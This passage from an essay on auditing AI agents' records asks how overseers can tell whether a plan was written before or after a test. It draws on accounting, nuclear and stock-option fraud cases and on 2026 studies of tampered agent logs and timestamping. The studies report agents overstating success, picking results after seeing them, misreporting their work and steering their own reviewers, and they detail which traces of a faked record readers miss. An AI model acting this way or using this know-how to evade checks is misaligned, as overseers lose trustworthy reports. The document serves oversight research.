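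The tribunal believed that the deception came to light only because KPMG reported it. The inspectors had not uncovered it, even though they had the false papers and could question the people who had written them. The FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) adds that after reporting the deception, KPMG consulted the regulator and carried out three reviews. According to Highley and colleagues, the tribunal described the emails and other documents from the time that KPMG handed over as fundamental to its decisions.

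The auditors claimed that these were early documents somebody had forgotten to file, and so avoided the usual treatment of a late entry. An overseer can prevent this by treating every document outside the closed file as late, whatever its date, until independent evidence shows it is older. This rule would sometimes be unfair to an honest auditor who forgot to file a document. But it would only lower the document's value as evidence, and the auditor could still submit it with an explanation.

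### Rounds that nobody walked

Workers at nuclear plants make regular rounds to check equipment and log what they find. In *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, warned that mechanics, technicians and operators at several plants might have falsified their logs. It reminded them of the penalties, including criminal ones.

The plants' security computers recorded who entered controlled areas, so an inspector could compare the log of a round with the door records for the same period. If a worker had logged a check in a room that nobody had entered, the entry was probably false.

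The notice did not require plant owners to do anything, but many started checking whether staff were doing their assigned work. The NRC then did its own inspections, and at 30 or more plant sites it found at least one discrepancy between the security records and the written logs. Some discrepancies may have been innocent, since a worker might have followed a colleague through an open door without using a card. Still, mismatches at so many sites suggest that the problem went beyond a few careless plants.

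The door records worked as a check because they existed for another purpose and the people filling in the logs did not write them. But they could show only that a worker had entered a room, not that the worker had read the gauge. An agent's tool calls have the same limit, because a record that the agent opened a file doesn't show that it checked the file properly.

### Two days to report a stock option

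A stock option lets an executive buy shares in the future at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. The lower the price on that day, the more the option is worth. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that share prices tended to rise after these grants. They later noticed that prices also tended to fall beforehand, so companies seemed unusually good at choosing days when the price was low.

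Backdating was one possible explanation. A company could look back over several weeks of prices, choose a day when the price had been low and write that date on the grant. Before August 29, 2002, executives often had weeks or months to report a grant, so readers of the public record could not tell that the date was false. From that day, executives had to report grants to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days.

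Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, compared share prices around grants before and after the change. The pattern became much weaker after the change, though faster reporting should have made little difference if companies had merely been good at predicting prices. The pattern disappeared for grants that executives reported within one day but persisted for those they reported later, and it tended to be stronger the longer the delay. Heron and Lie concluded that backdating accounted for most of the original pattern.

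The comparison over time would be weak evidence alone, because the filing rule was part of a wider set of reforms after the Enron scandal. The link with reporting delays strengthens the case. Companies that report late may differ from others in several ways, but backdating directly explains why the pattern should grow with the delay.

A simple calculation shows why a short deadline helps. Suppose a share price moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ per day. Someone who can choose the lowest price from today and the previous n trading days will, on average, find one that is below today's price by about

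0.4 × σ × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n)

If σ is 2.5% of the share price, looking back two days gives a price about 1.7% lower on average, and looking back 30 trading days gives one about 9.6% lower. The two-day rule therefore greatly reduces the benefit of backdating but doesn't eliminate it.

The rule worked less well when executives ignored it, because those who filed late could still backdate. A deadline has little force unless a regulator notices and penalises late filing. It also can't stop a company from granting options just before it announces good news and reporting the date truthfully. In a later study, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), Heron and Lie estimated that companies had manipulated 23% of unscheduled grants priced at market before the rule and 10% afterwards.

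A two-day deadline would be useless for agents. Share prices usually take weeks to move far, but the caching test produced its results within 40 minutes, so an agent could run it many times in two days and still file its plan on time. The 14 days allowed for audit files would be even worse. The deadline, like an outside timestamp, has to fall before the test starts.

### Do these rules produce honesty or just paperwork?

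One objection to all such rules is that they make people produce documents without making those people more honest. When the PCAOB proposed its audit standard, some commenters predicted that it would increase the volume of documentation but not the quality. The board partly accepted the point and required auditors to record only the procedures, the evidence and the final conclusions, not every conversation or interim conclusion.

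Experience in the drug industry gives the objection some support. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, published by a professional body for drug engineering, Buta argues that many companies log who changed what and when, and assume that this satisfies the audit-trail rule. In 2018, 40 years after the duty to record work as it was done came into force, the FDA reported that its inspectors had increasingly found violations involving data integrity. More companies may have broken the rules, but inspectors may also have looked harder, or electronic records may have made violations easier to find.

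A more serious version of the objection is that demanding a record can give people a reason to invent one, as it did in the KPMG and nuclear cases. The KPMG auditors created false documents because inspectors were going to judge the audit by its documents. Nuclear workers had to log every round, and a false entry was the easiest way for someone who had skipped a round to meet that requirement. An overseer who rejects any folder without a plan gives an agent a similar incentive.

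The stock-option case is the best evidence on the other side. The two-day rule required companies to give the grant date to somebody else before they could learn much from later prices, and the suspicious pattern shrank. The rule did not require longer explanations of grants or a signed declaration of honesty. The nuclear case also shows that false paperwork can be useful to an investigator. If a worker skips a round and logs it anyway, the entry is a specific claim that the door record can disprove, whereas a worker who left the log blank could claim to have forgotten to fill it in.

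The cases suggest that requiring a new document does little for honesty if the same person does the work, writes the document and supplies its date. The rules worked better when somebody else received the date or kept a separate record. This evidence is limited because none of the cases was an experiment and investigators can only count the deceptions they discover. They might never have counted KPMG's false papers if the firm had kept quiet.

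Penalties may not work as well on agents as they do on people. The US rules on electronic records require companies to hold individuals responsible for what they sign, to deter falsification. Fines and exclusion from a profession can deter an accountant but may not deter an agent, which has no licence to lose. Penalties could still influence the company that runs the agent, chooses its harness and decides what it can edit. The FDA similarly warns that record-keeping systems can break down when managers don't support a culture of quality.

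### What present law asks of AI records

The EU's AI Act will require records from "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive areas. According to Kainan and Hershman, after the July 2026 amendment the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

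Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Auditors, by contrast, must keep their files for seven years. An overseer who begins to doubt an agent's work after a year might find that the operator has lawfully deleted the logs.

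Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Kainan and Hershman stress that keeping a log does not fulfil the oversight duty. A company could store every tool call and still give no one the means to interrupt the agent.

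Automatic logging should produce records that are contemporaneous in the FDA's sense, because the system writes them as events happen. But the Act does not prescribe a format for recording an agent's session, and Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. These articles also do not require an agent to write its plan before running a test. The nearest rule, in Article 11, requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, but it covers documents about the system, not the plans and logs that an agent writes for each task.

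These duties will not apply to many coding agents. The high-risk rules do not cover a development tool just because somebody used it to make another product, so the agent in the caching example would probably be exempt.

Older laws may affect some agents sooner. The wording of section 211.100(b) contains no exemption for drug production records written by software, so a manufacturer that has an agent write them must still document the work at the time it is done. The FDA also requires companies to be able to trace changes in these records to a specific individual, and objects to shared logins for that reason. If an agent makes entries under an employee's login, the audit trail will show the employee's name beside work the employee may never have seen.

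## Can a reader tell that a record was backfilled or altered?

The inspectors in the KPMG case missed the false documents even though they could question the people who wrote them. An overseer reviewing an agent's work often has only the documents. No study appears to have tested whether readers can tell plans written before the work from plans written afterward. Researchers have tested whether readers notice altered logs, flawed research and false reports, and the results give some idea of how well readers would spot backfilled records.

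### 115 altered records

The closest test is the *Hearsay* benchmark, in which Dai and colleagues gave coding agents 14 software tasks. Eight re-created faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. Five harnesses ran each task twice, using Claude Sonnet 5 with a limit of seven minutes per run.

The researchers then copied 115 of the resulting records and changed one thing in each copy. In 46 copies they removed an entry, such as a message or a tool's output. In 28 they rewrote one, for example by turning a failed test into a pass. In the other 41 they added an entry for something that never happened. Three models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions, so they could not compare the two versions. Twenty volunteers also read the records, with three judging each copy.

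Crude changes would have made the task too easy, so before the experiment the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 both copies of each record side by side and asked which one they had altered. At first it was right 84% of the time, because the script that made the changes left traces. Some added entries lacked fresh identifiers or timestamps, and some token counts no longer matched the text. After five rounds of repairs, the model was right 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still right on 61% of the repaired pairs, so the screening worked best against Claude Sonnet 5, the model used for it.

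The table below shows how often each reader flagged altered and clean records. The last two columns are calculated assuming that one record in ten is altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Chance that a flagged record is altered | Chance that an unflagged record is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
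| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 29% | 7% |

If 100 of an overseer's 1,000 records were altered, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 49 of them and 45 of the 900 clean ones, so about 52% of its flags would be right. Gemini would flag 85 of the altered records but also 378 clean ones, so only about 18% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of the records were altered, even Claude's flags would be right only 9% of the time. An overseer could use these models' flags to choose which records to investigate, but not to reject an agent's work.

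Gemini's detection rate is high partly because it tends to flag clean records too. It flagged 18 of the 20 clean records from one harness, SWE-agent. The researchers had shortened those records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which seem to have looked like tampering.

Missing entries were harder to notice than added ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 66% of records with an added entry but only 39% of those with one removed, and the size of the change made little difference. DeepSeek flagged 80% of additions and 22% of removals, but it also flagged 20% of clean records, so it essentially couldn't detect omissions. These results are discouraging for spotting backfilled plans, which are likely to mislead by what they leave out, such as the four measures that hardly moved in the caching test.

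In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made a harness called aider write false records during the run, rather than altering them afterward. It left the model's reply out of 14 records and added a sentence reporting a test that never ran to 14 others. The researchers then asked two models directly whether each record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 objected to all 14 records with the invented sentence and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 11 of 14 records with the invented sentence and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its objections did not help tell the two apart.

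Whether Claude spotted the invented sentence depended on what it was asked. When asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An overseer who asks a model to summarise a log should therefore not assume the model has also checked it.

None of these records was written late, and late records could be harder or easier to spot. They could be harder because an altered log may contradict itself, whereas the 10:40 plan in the caching example agrees with everything else in the folder. They could be easier because an agent that forgot to write a plan is unlikely to spend five rounds removing the traces. If the overseer has the harness's log, it should also show that the agent created the plan file after running the test. Readers with only the folder would probably do worse than the readers in this experiment, but readers who have the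 log and check the order could do much better.

### Readers who overrate their evidence

Dai and colleagues also asked the models to quote the passages that supported their answers and to say whether each one was corroborated, meaning it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written each passage. This check was lenient because it accepted a tool's output as corroboration even though the harness itself had recorded that output.

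All three models overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 estimated 87%, while the program's figure was 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini they were 96% and 41%. Between 4% and 15% of the models' quotations did not appear in the material. The researchers predicted that Claude's gap on new runs by an OpenAI model would be at least 10 points, and it was 30.

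A reader who makes this mistake is likely to treat a log the agent wrote from memory at the end of the job as independent support for the agent's summary.

Ryan Greenblatt describes similar problems in the Redwood Research essay, though this is again one person's experience. A model told to review another agent's work critically, and not to trust the existing descriptions, gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. But agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the agents had achieved something they hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Runs in which the agent cheated could also get better reviews than honest runs, because the agent overstated what it had done.

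*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this effect in a small experiment. Models audited 16 saved research projects, with and without a summary by the agent that had done the work. For the two Claude models that completed the comparison, adding the summary never changed the majority verdict on a project. Sixteen projects are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The auditors also had an explicit list of defects to look for, whereas Greenblatt was often working on large tasks that were hard to check. A reviewer probably depends more on the write-up when the work itself is hard to check.

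### Checking a report against the trajectory

Readers do much better when they can compare a report with a trajectory they trust. Yang, He and colleagues took this approach in their study of coding agents' reports. To find out what kinds of false statements agents make, they first searched the SWE-chat collection for cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

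They sorted 339 such claims into four overlapping categories. Overstated success was the largest, at 69%. In one case, the agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project. Misreported observations, such as a count or the result of a check, made up 13%, and faulty technical explanations made up 12%. In 8% of the claims, the agent attributed real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version.

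Only 13 claims were about whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. This category is the closest to backfilling, but the small number doesn't mean that late writing is rare. The collection includes only claims where a user noticed the problem, and it is hard for a user to notice that a plan was written late if the plan has no date.

The researchers then built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, searches the earlier trajectory for evidence about each one, and uses the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

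On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple question. Its alarms were correct 91% of the time, compared with 79%. On macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector reached 93% and the simple question 80%. The same team labelled the claims and designed the detector, so the labels and the detector may share some errors. The experiment also compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much the categories contributed.

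FaithDetector could treat the trajectory as correct, an advantage the readers in *Hearsay* lacked. If the harness had left out a tool call, the detector would have missed it, as any other reader would. But where the log is complete and accurate, software could check claims about the order of work in the same way, by finding when the agent first wrote the plan and when it first ran the test. Yang, He and colleagues did not measure how well their detector does this.

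### Results chosen after the fact

A reader who checks a report against the trajectory can confirm every number in it and still miss that the agent chose which number to report because it looked good. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 selected results in this way. For each system, they used 20 projects with five candidate experiments each. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data.

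The researchers then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. The AI Scientist v2 went from choosing the candidate with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time to 31.5%. It had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it chose that candidate 49% of the time once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory went from choosing the candidate with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time to 43.5%.

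This kind of selection was one of four flaws in Luo and colleagues' test, where access to logs and code raised a language model's overall accuracy to 74%. From the paper alone, the model flagged 32% of the projects affected by selection and 25% of the unaffected ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 67% of the affected projects and 27% of the unaffected ones. If one project in ten had this flaw, about 12% of flags would be right from the paper alone and 22% with the logs and code. The added records therefore help a good deal, but most flags would still be false alarms. The researchers inserted some of the other flaws by hand, so the overall accuracy may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

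The logs help because they can include experiments that the system didn't report. That benefit disappears if nobody saved the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons an agent silently discarded.

Both systems that Luo and colleagues tested are old, as are the models that ran them, but a newer experiment suggests that the problem remains. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would have done so about 5% of the time. The request encouraged the agents to search for something impressive, so the rates are probably lower on ordinary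 tasks.

Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection by running the agent again, which people can't do with a human researcher. They reset the agent and give it the same instructions many times, each time with a different part of the data. They also run the agent's original analysis on each part to see where it gives a result at least as strong as the one the agent reported. If the agent chooses that analysis more often where it looks good, the results are influencing the choice. The strength of the influence is

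λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis, given that it looks good) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis)

A λ of 1 means the result did not affect the choice. The method also corrects the reported p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, by multiplying it by λ to account for the agent's selection. With a reported p-value of 0.03 and a λ of 2, the corrected value is 0.06, which no longer passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

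The agents' accounts did not reliably show how they had chosen their analyses. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report an analysis when it looked good, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

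An overseer could try something similar with the caching change by giving the agent different samples of the measurements. If the agent names the slowest requests as its measure only when they improved, the 10:40 plan probably followed the result. This test requires many runs with the same model, tools and instructions, and it doesn't work if a person revised the instructions after seeing the data. It also can't show when the agent wrote a particular file. But it addresses the main harm of a late plan, which is that the agent can freely choose its measure.

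### Clues to late writing

When a rerun is impractical, an overseer can look for clues in the files. The most obvious are file and commit times. In the caching example, the agent saved everything in a single commit, so the commit history doesn't show which file was written first. Separate commits would help a little, but Git, the software usually used to store them, normally takes the date from the computer's clock and lets the user set a different one. A file's modification time is also unreliable, because correcting a typo at 10:40 can make a plan written at 9:50 look as if it was written at 10:40.

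Nobody appears to have measured how often such times expose a backfilled plan. The nearest evidence comes from the screening in *Hearsay*, where a model could usually pick out the altered copy until the researchers repaired the missing timestamps and other traces. Careless changes can therefore leave detectable evidence. But the researchers repaired several things at once, so the effect of the timestamps alone is unknown. The model could also compare the altered copy with the original, which an overseer would not have.

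A reference to something that didn't exist at the record's stated time is a stronger clue. Suppose the agent heads its plan "09:45", but the plan cites a results file whose name includes an identifier that the test software generated at 10:02. The agent could not have known that name at 9:45. A reference to "results.csv" would be much weaker evidence, because a plan can name files that the agent intends to create. Yang, He and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), although the pull request had been closed and merged more than an hour before the fix existed. This single case doesn't show how often the clue works.

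A prediction that closely matches the result can also suggest that the plan was written afterwards. If the plan predicts that the slowest requests will take 610 milliseconds and the test finds 612, the overseer should ask where the prediction came from. A pass criterion just below the measured improvement is suspicious for the same reason. However, the agent may have known the service well or seen earlier measurements, and an agent that does backfill a plan can easily avoid detection this way by leaving out precise numbers.

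The success rate across many plans would be more informative than one lucky prediction. In the earlier calculation, where one change in ten really helps, about 12.5% of tests pass if agents fix their measure in advance and 46% pass if they choose from ten measures afterwards. Over 40 tasks, that is about 5 successes compared with 18. An agent with unusually good ideas would also succeed often, so a high success rate is grounds for investigation but doesn't prove backfilling. This method is plausible, but no study has tested it on agents' plans.

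Tests that mirror the code, like the one that expected the wrong expiry time, are a weaker sign of backfilling, because an agent that misunderstood the requirement could make the same mistake in both, whichever it wrote first. The overseer can tell from the match that the test is poor, which matters more than when it was written. Again, nobody appears to have measured how reliably this clue distinguishes late tests from early ones.

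Software can easily check some other clues. Yang, Shi and colleagues' system, VeriLoop, searches the logs for the decimal numbers in a report and checks that the signs match. It also scans the code for results typed in directly and for invented data that the program uses when real data are missing. On the 16 saved projects, these checks blocked five of the seven defective ones and two of the nine sound ones. One of the five defective projects was blocked for an unrelated reason. The researchers had seen these projects before they finalised the rules. They also disclose that they relabelled one project from defective to sound after an internal audit.

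On 18 reports from new tasks, VeriLoop wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers. None of those reports contained the misconduct the tasks were designed to tempt agents into, so the test couldn't measure how much the checks miss. The researchers also applied VeriLoop to seven showcase papers by another automated system, AI-Researcher, and found that the available logs did not support 25 results in three of the papers. One paper reported a score of 0.1226, but the highest value for that measure in any log was 0.0693. These checks can expose false numbers, but they would not catch a backfilled plan whose numbers are all true.

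One of VeriLoop's checks does concern order. The system gives every entry in its register of the agent's claims a sequence number, and the check fails if the agent rewords a claim after adding the latest evidence for it. But an agent could run a test, register a claim that fits the result and only then add the evidence. Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't show that the agent registered the claim before the run, unless someone saved a copy of the register elsewhere beforehand.

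Their own case study has this weakness. They write that they registered four hypotheses before training a set of image-recognition models, then rebuilt the register after the runs because they had changed part of the software. They disclose this in an appendix, but the register they published is the rebuilt one, so a reader can't use it to confirm what the original said.

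## How can a system prove that the plan came before the result?

Yang, Shi and colleagues' case study would have been easier to check with a copy of their original register that had a trustworthy date. Cryptographers have known how to produce such copies since the early 1990s, and in 2026 several AI researchers used their methods to register plans for experiments. Those cases show how well the methods work, but not how often agents backfill plans or whether the methods would stop them from doing so.

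### Chaining the entries

Software can save each entry in a process record with a hash that also covers the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose the agent in the caching example logs its plan, the start of the test, the results and a closing summary. Then h_1 covers the plan, h_2 covers the start of the test together with h_1, and so on. The last hash, h_4, depends on every character of all four entries.

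If the agent later changes the pass criterion in the plan, h_1 changes and no longer fits h_2. But the agent can recompute h_2, h_3 and h_4 almost instantly, and the new chain will be consistent. The overseer can detect the change only by comparing the new chain with an old hash. If the overseer received h_4 at the end of the run, the altered chain's last hash will not match it. Removing the last entry is even easier, because the shorter chain ending in h_3 is still valid. Only someone who kept h_4 would know that an entry was missing.

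Git builds a chain like this automatically, since each commit's hash covers the hash of the one before. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this chain was edited. To prepare their repository for publication, the researchers rewrote its history to remove a file containing the full text of seventeen sources they had audited. All 251 commits kept their authors, dates and subject lines, but 54 commit hashes went out of date. Anyone who had noted one of the old hashes could tell that the history had changed, but the dates alone would not have shown it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls the Git timestamp on its plans "the immutable mark", but that is true only if somebody else holds a copy.

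### Getting a date from someone else

The internet standard RFC 3161 defines how to request a timestamp from an outside service. The sender submits a hash of the plan, and the service adds the current time, signs the two together and returns them. The service never sees the plan. But if the plan is short and predictable, an outsider who obtains the hash could work out the plan by hashing likely versions until one matches. Adding a long random string to the plan before hashing prevents this.

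The sender still has to trust the service's clock and honesty. Brömme credits Haber and Stornetta's *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991) with introducing cryptographic timestamping. One of their solutions links the certificates, so that each new one includes a hash from earlier ones. To backdate a document, the service would then have to change certificates that its other customers already hold.

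Long chains are slow to check. To prove that a plan is the first entry in a log of a million, the log's keeper has to supply a hash for every later entry. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed arranging the hashes in a tree instead. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash is left at the top. A tree of a million entries has about 20 levels, so 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to it. The keeper can use a similarly short list to prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees to let outsiders check that nobody has removed or replaced an entry.

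Researchers often get their outside date from GitHub, a website that stores Git repositories. A researcher can set the commit's own date, but GitHub also records when the researcher uploads, or "pushes", the commit to its servers. *Inside the Trap* (2026) makes this distinction in its list of registrations and takes the push times from GitHub's log. The two times can be far apart. For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the researchers marked their protocol as final on their own machine on October 13, but the outside evidence starts at 12:25 the next day, when they pushed it.

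Outside dates can also be too imprecise. Brömme notes that dating each record immediately gives the most precise time, but costs more and reveals more about the activity than dating records in batches. A service that dates one batch an hour couldn't prove that the plan came before the caching test, because a plan written at 9:50 might be timestamped 10:00, when the test begins.

### Why two timestamps don't establish an order

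Brömme's evidence model separates three claims. A hash supports a claim of integrity, meaning that the file is the same as the one somebody hashed. An outside timestamp supports a claim of existence, meaning that the hash existed by a certain time. References from each record to the one before support only what Brömme calls declared ordering, meaning the order in which somebody entered the records. If an agent runs a test at 10:00 and then enters its plan, followed by its results, at 10:40, the chain is still valid and shows the plan first.

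Adding timestamps doesn't fix this. Let p be the time when the agent wrote the plan and r the time when it first had the result. The overseer wants to know whether p < r. If an outside service dates the plan at T_p and the result at T_r, the overseer learns only that

p ≤ T_p and r ≤ T_r

Each timestamp shows only the latest time at which the plan or result could have been created. Even if T_p is earlier than T_r, the agent may have had the result first. For example, an agent could run the test at 10:00, write the plan at 10:40, have it timestamped at 10:41, and wait until 10:50 to submit the results for timestamping. Both timestamps would be correct and in the expected order, but the plan would still be backfilled. Human researchers who preregister a finished study exploit the same gap between getting a result and recording it.

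*A Concurrent Structured Record* gives only limited evidence that the data labels came before the results. In the first phase of the study, the researchers pushed both in a single upload, so GitHub's log can't show which came first. In the second phase, they pushed the labels at 15:47 and the results almost nine minutes later. This shows that they didn't change the labels after publishing the results. But it doesn't rule out that they ran the analysis before 15:47, because the results could have existed before they were uploaded.

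To establish the order, the overseer also needs an earliest possible time for the result. If the result could not have existed before some time B, and B is later than T_p, then

p ≤ T_p < B ≤ r

and the plan must have come first. The test therefore has to depend on something that was not available before B.

### Tying the run to the plan

The easiest method is to have the harness write the plan's hash into the log when the test starts. Nobody can know the hash of a plan that doesn't exist yet, so the plan must be older than that log entry. However, the measurements may also be older than the entry, since anyone who controls the log can add the hash afterwards. The link between plan and result is stronger if the hash affects the test itself, for example by determining which users receive cached answers. Even then, the agent could keep rewording the plan until the hash produced a convenient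 split of users.

A random number avoids that problem if an outside service issues it after the plan has its timestamp. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* took its random seeds from such a service. But an agent could still have run the test beforehand with a different number and learned roughly what to expect.

New data give the best protection, because an agent can't measure requests before they arrive. If the agent has already tried the test on older traffic, it may have a good idea of which measure will improve, but an improvement that happened by chance will probably not appear again in the new traffic.

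The table below shows how the caching test could combine these methods.

| Time | What happens | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent writes the plan, and the harness hashes it | Nothing yet |
| 9:51 | A timestamping service dates the hash | The plan existed by 9:51 |
| 9:55 | A public service issues a random number | Nobody knew the number before 9:55 |
| 10:00 | The harness uses the number to decide which users get cached answers, and starts measuring new traffic | This split of users can't be older than 9:55 |
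| 10:30 | The test ends, and the harness adds the results to the chain | The entry refers to the plan and the random number |
| 10:31 | The timestamping service dates the latest hash | The results existed by 10:31, and later changes will be detectable |

The plan then dates from 9:51 or earlier, and the result from 9:55 or later. The overseer can recompute the split from the random number and check that the measurements match it. An agent with only old measurements would be very unlikely to have used the same split. It could still invent measurements for the right users, so the overseer also needs evidence from outside the agent's control that the requests arrived after 10:00.

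If the agent writes the plan after the test, none of this can make it look as if the plan came first, and the log entry for the test will not refer to any plan.

### How researchers tied their runs to plans in 2026

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether a language model playing a text adventure would admit that it had not finished its quest. For the second series of games, Bronder committed the rules for interpreting the results at 01:35:01 on July 9, and the main run started 18 seconds later. The testing software noted in the header of the run's log that nobody had changed the code since that commit. It also recorded the commit's hash there, so the header must have been written after the rules.

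Bronder's claim that forging this order would require fabricating hours of games and millions of tokens of text seems too strong, because somebody who controlled the files could replace the hash in the header of a real run's log before anyone outside had a copy. The evidence is also weaker for some runs. Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while it was running, though before reading any results. In a smaller run from the second series, the header shows that the code had uncommitted changes, so the commit hash doesn't fully identify what ran. Bronder discloses both problems and planned to use a registry and cryptographic timestamps for the third series.

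Nakayashiki (2026) got an outside timestamp for the plan of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, a study of whether agents check old notes before relying on them. On August 25, Nakayashiki hashed the plan's 23 files, listed the hashes in one file, and sent that file's hash to OpenTimestamps, a public timestamping service, at 23:05:06. At 23:06:19, Nakayashiki committed a registration record that included the hash. The program that ran the experiment could not start without this record, and it saved the first result at 23:06:42.

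OpenTimestamps later anchored its proof in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. This makes the proof very hard to forge, but it shows only that the plan existed by the time the block containing the proof was added. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the block may well be later than the first result. A reader has to trust ordinary clocks to confirm the 96 seconds between submission and first result.

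Nakayashiki deposited the full plan on OSF only after the runs. All 23 files matched hashes made before the first run, but Nakayashiki still declined to call the deposit a preregistration. For later experiments, Nakayashiki deposited the plan before the runs. In one, the program could not start until Nakayashiki had downloaded the deposited plan again and confirmed that it matched the local copy exactly.

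*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, but with an earlier deposit. The researchers registered each part of their protocol on OSF before the corresponding round of the experiment. Their code collected data only if it was running unmodified from the registered commit. Before asking the first question, it saved the OSF registration's address in that round's record. OSF assigns the address, so the researchers presumably could not have known it before registering. As with Bronder's log, a reader must still trust that they did not edit the record later.

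### Dates that rest on the researchers' word

Other researchers acknowledge that their evidence is weaker. Tallam committed a decision rule to a private repository two days before running a pilot experiment for *Layered Mutability* (2026), and calls the registration "self-asserted" because no outsider had confirmed the date. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj also relied on their own repository's history for an 18,000-task experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), and say this is weaker than an external registry.

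Tallam later archived the repository publicly and treated this as making the order of events checkable. The archive lets readers inspect the rule, the code and the results, but its dates still come from Tallam's computer. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is clearer about this limit. It publishes the hashes and file times of 16 planning documents but warns that a deposit made now can't prove when a document was written. It offers the times "as a record, not as proof".

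Even honest records may not show whether the plan came before the result. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a check of the 88 registered predictions behind its claims. In 83 cases, the prediction was committed before the recorded time of the run, and in two it was not. For the other three, the registry did not name a result file. Training for those three began about a minute after the commit, but the two times came from different machines, whose clocks may have disagreed. A small gap matters much less if the run contains something that links it to the plan.

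The system also has to date the pass criterion itself. An agent could create a plan file at 9:50, leave the criterion blank and fill it in at 10:40, so the file's date wouldn't show when the criterion was set. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) avoids this by dating each threshold from the first commit that contained it, instead of the first commit of the file. In one case the threshold and the answer had entered the repository together, so the paper concedes that its record "can assert an ordering it cannot demonstrate". *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports the same problem with one of its registrations.

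Plans also change for good reasons, and each change needs its own date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) recorded 20 changes to its plan: 13 made before the first live check, six after it but before the researchers had seen any result for a group, and one after the analysis. A reader learns much more from this than from a single date for the plan, though these dates too come from the researchers' own computer. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes on OSF at four stages, including one for the final results. It recorded amendments between those stages in a private repository, so outsiders can date each amendment only to the next stage.

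### When the plan is also the program

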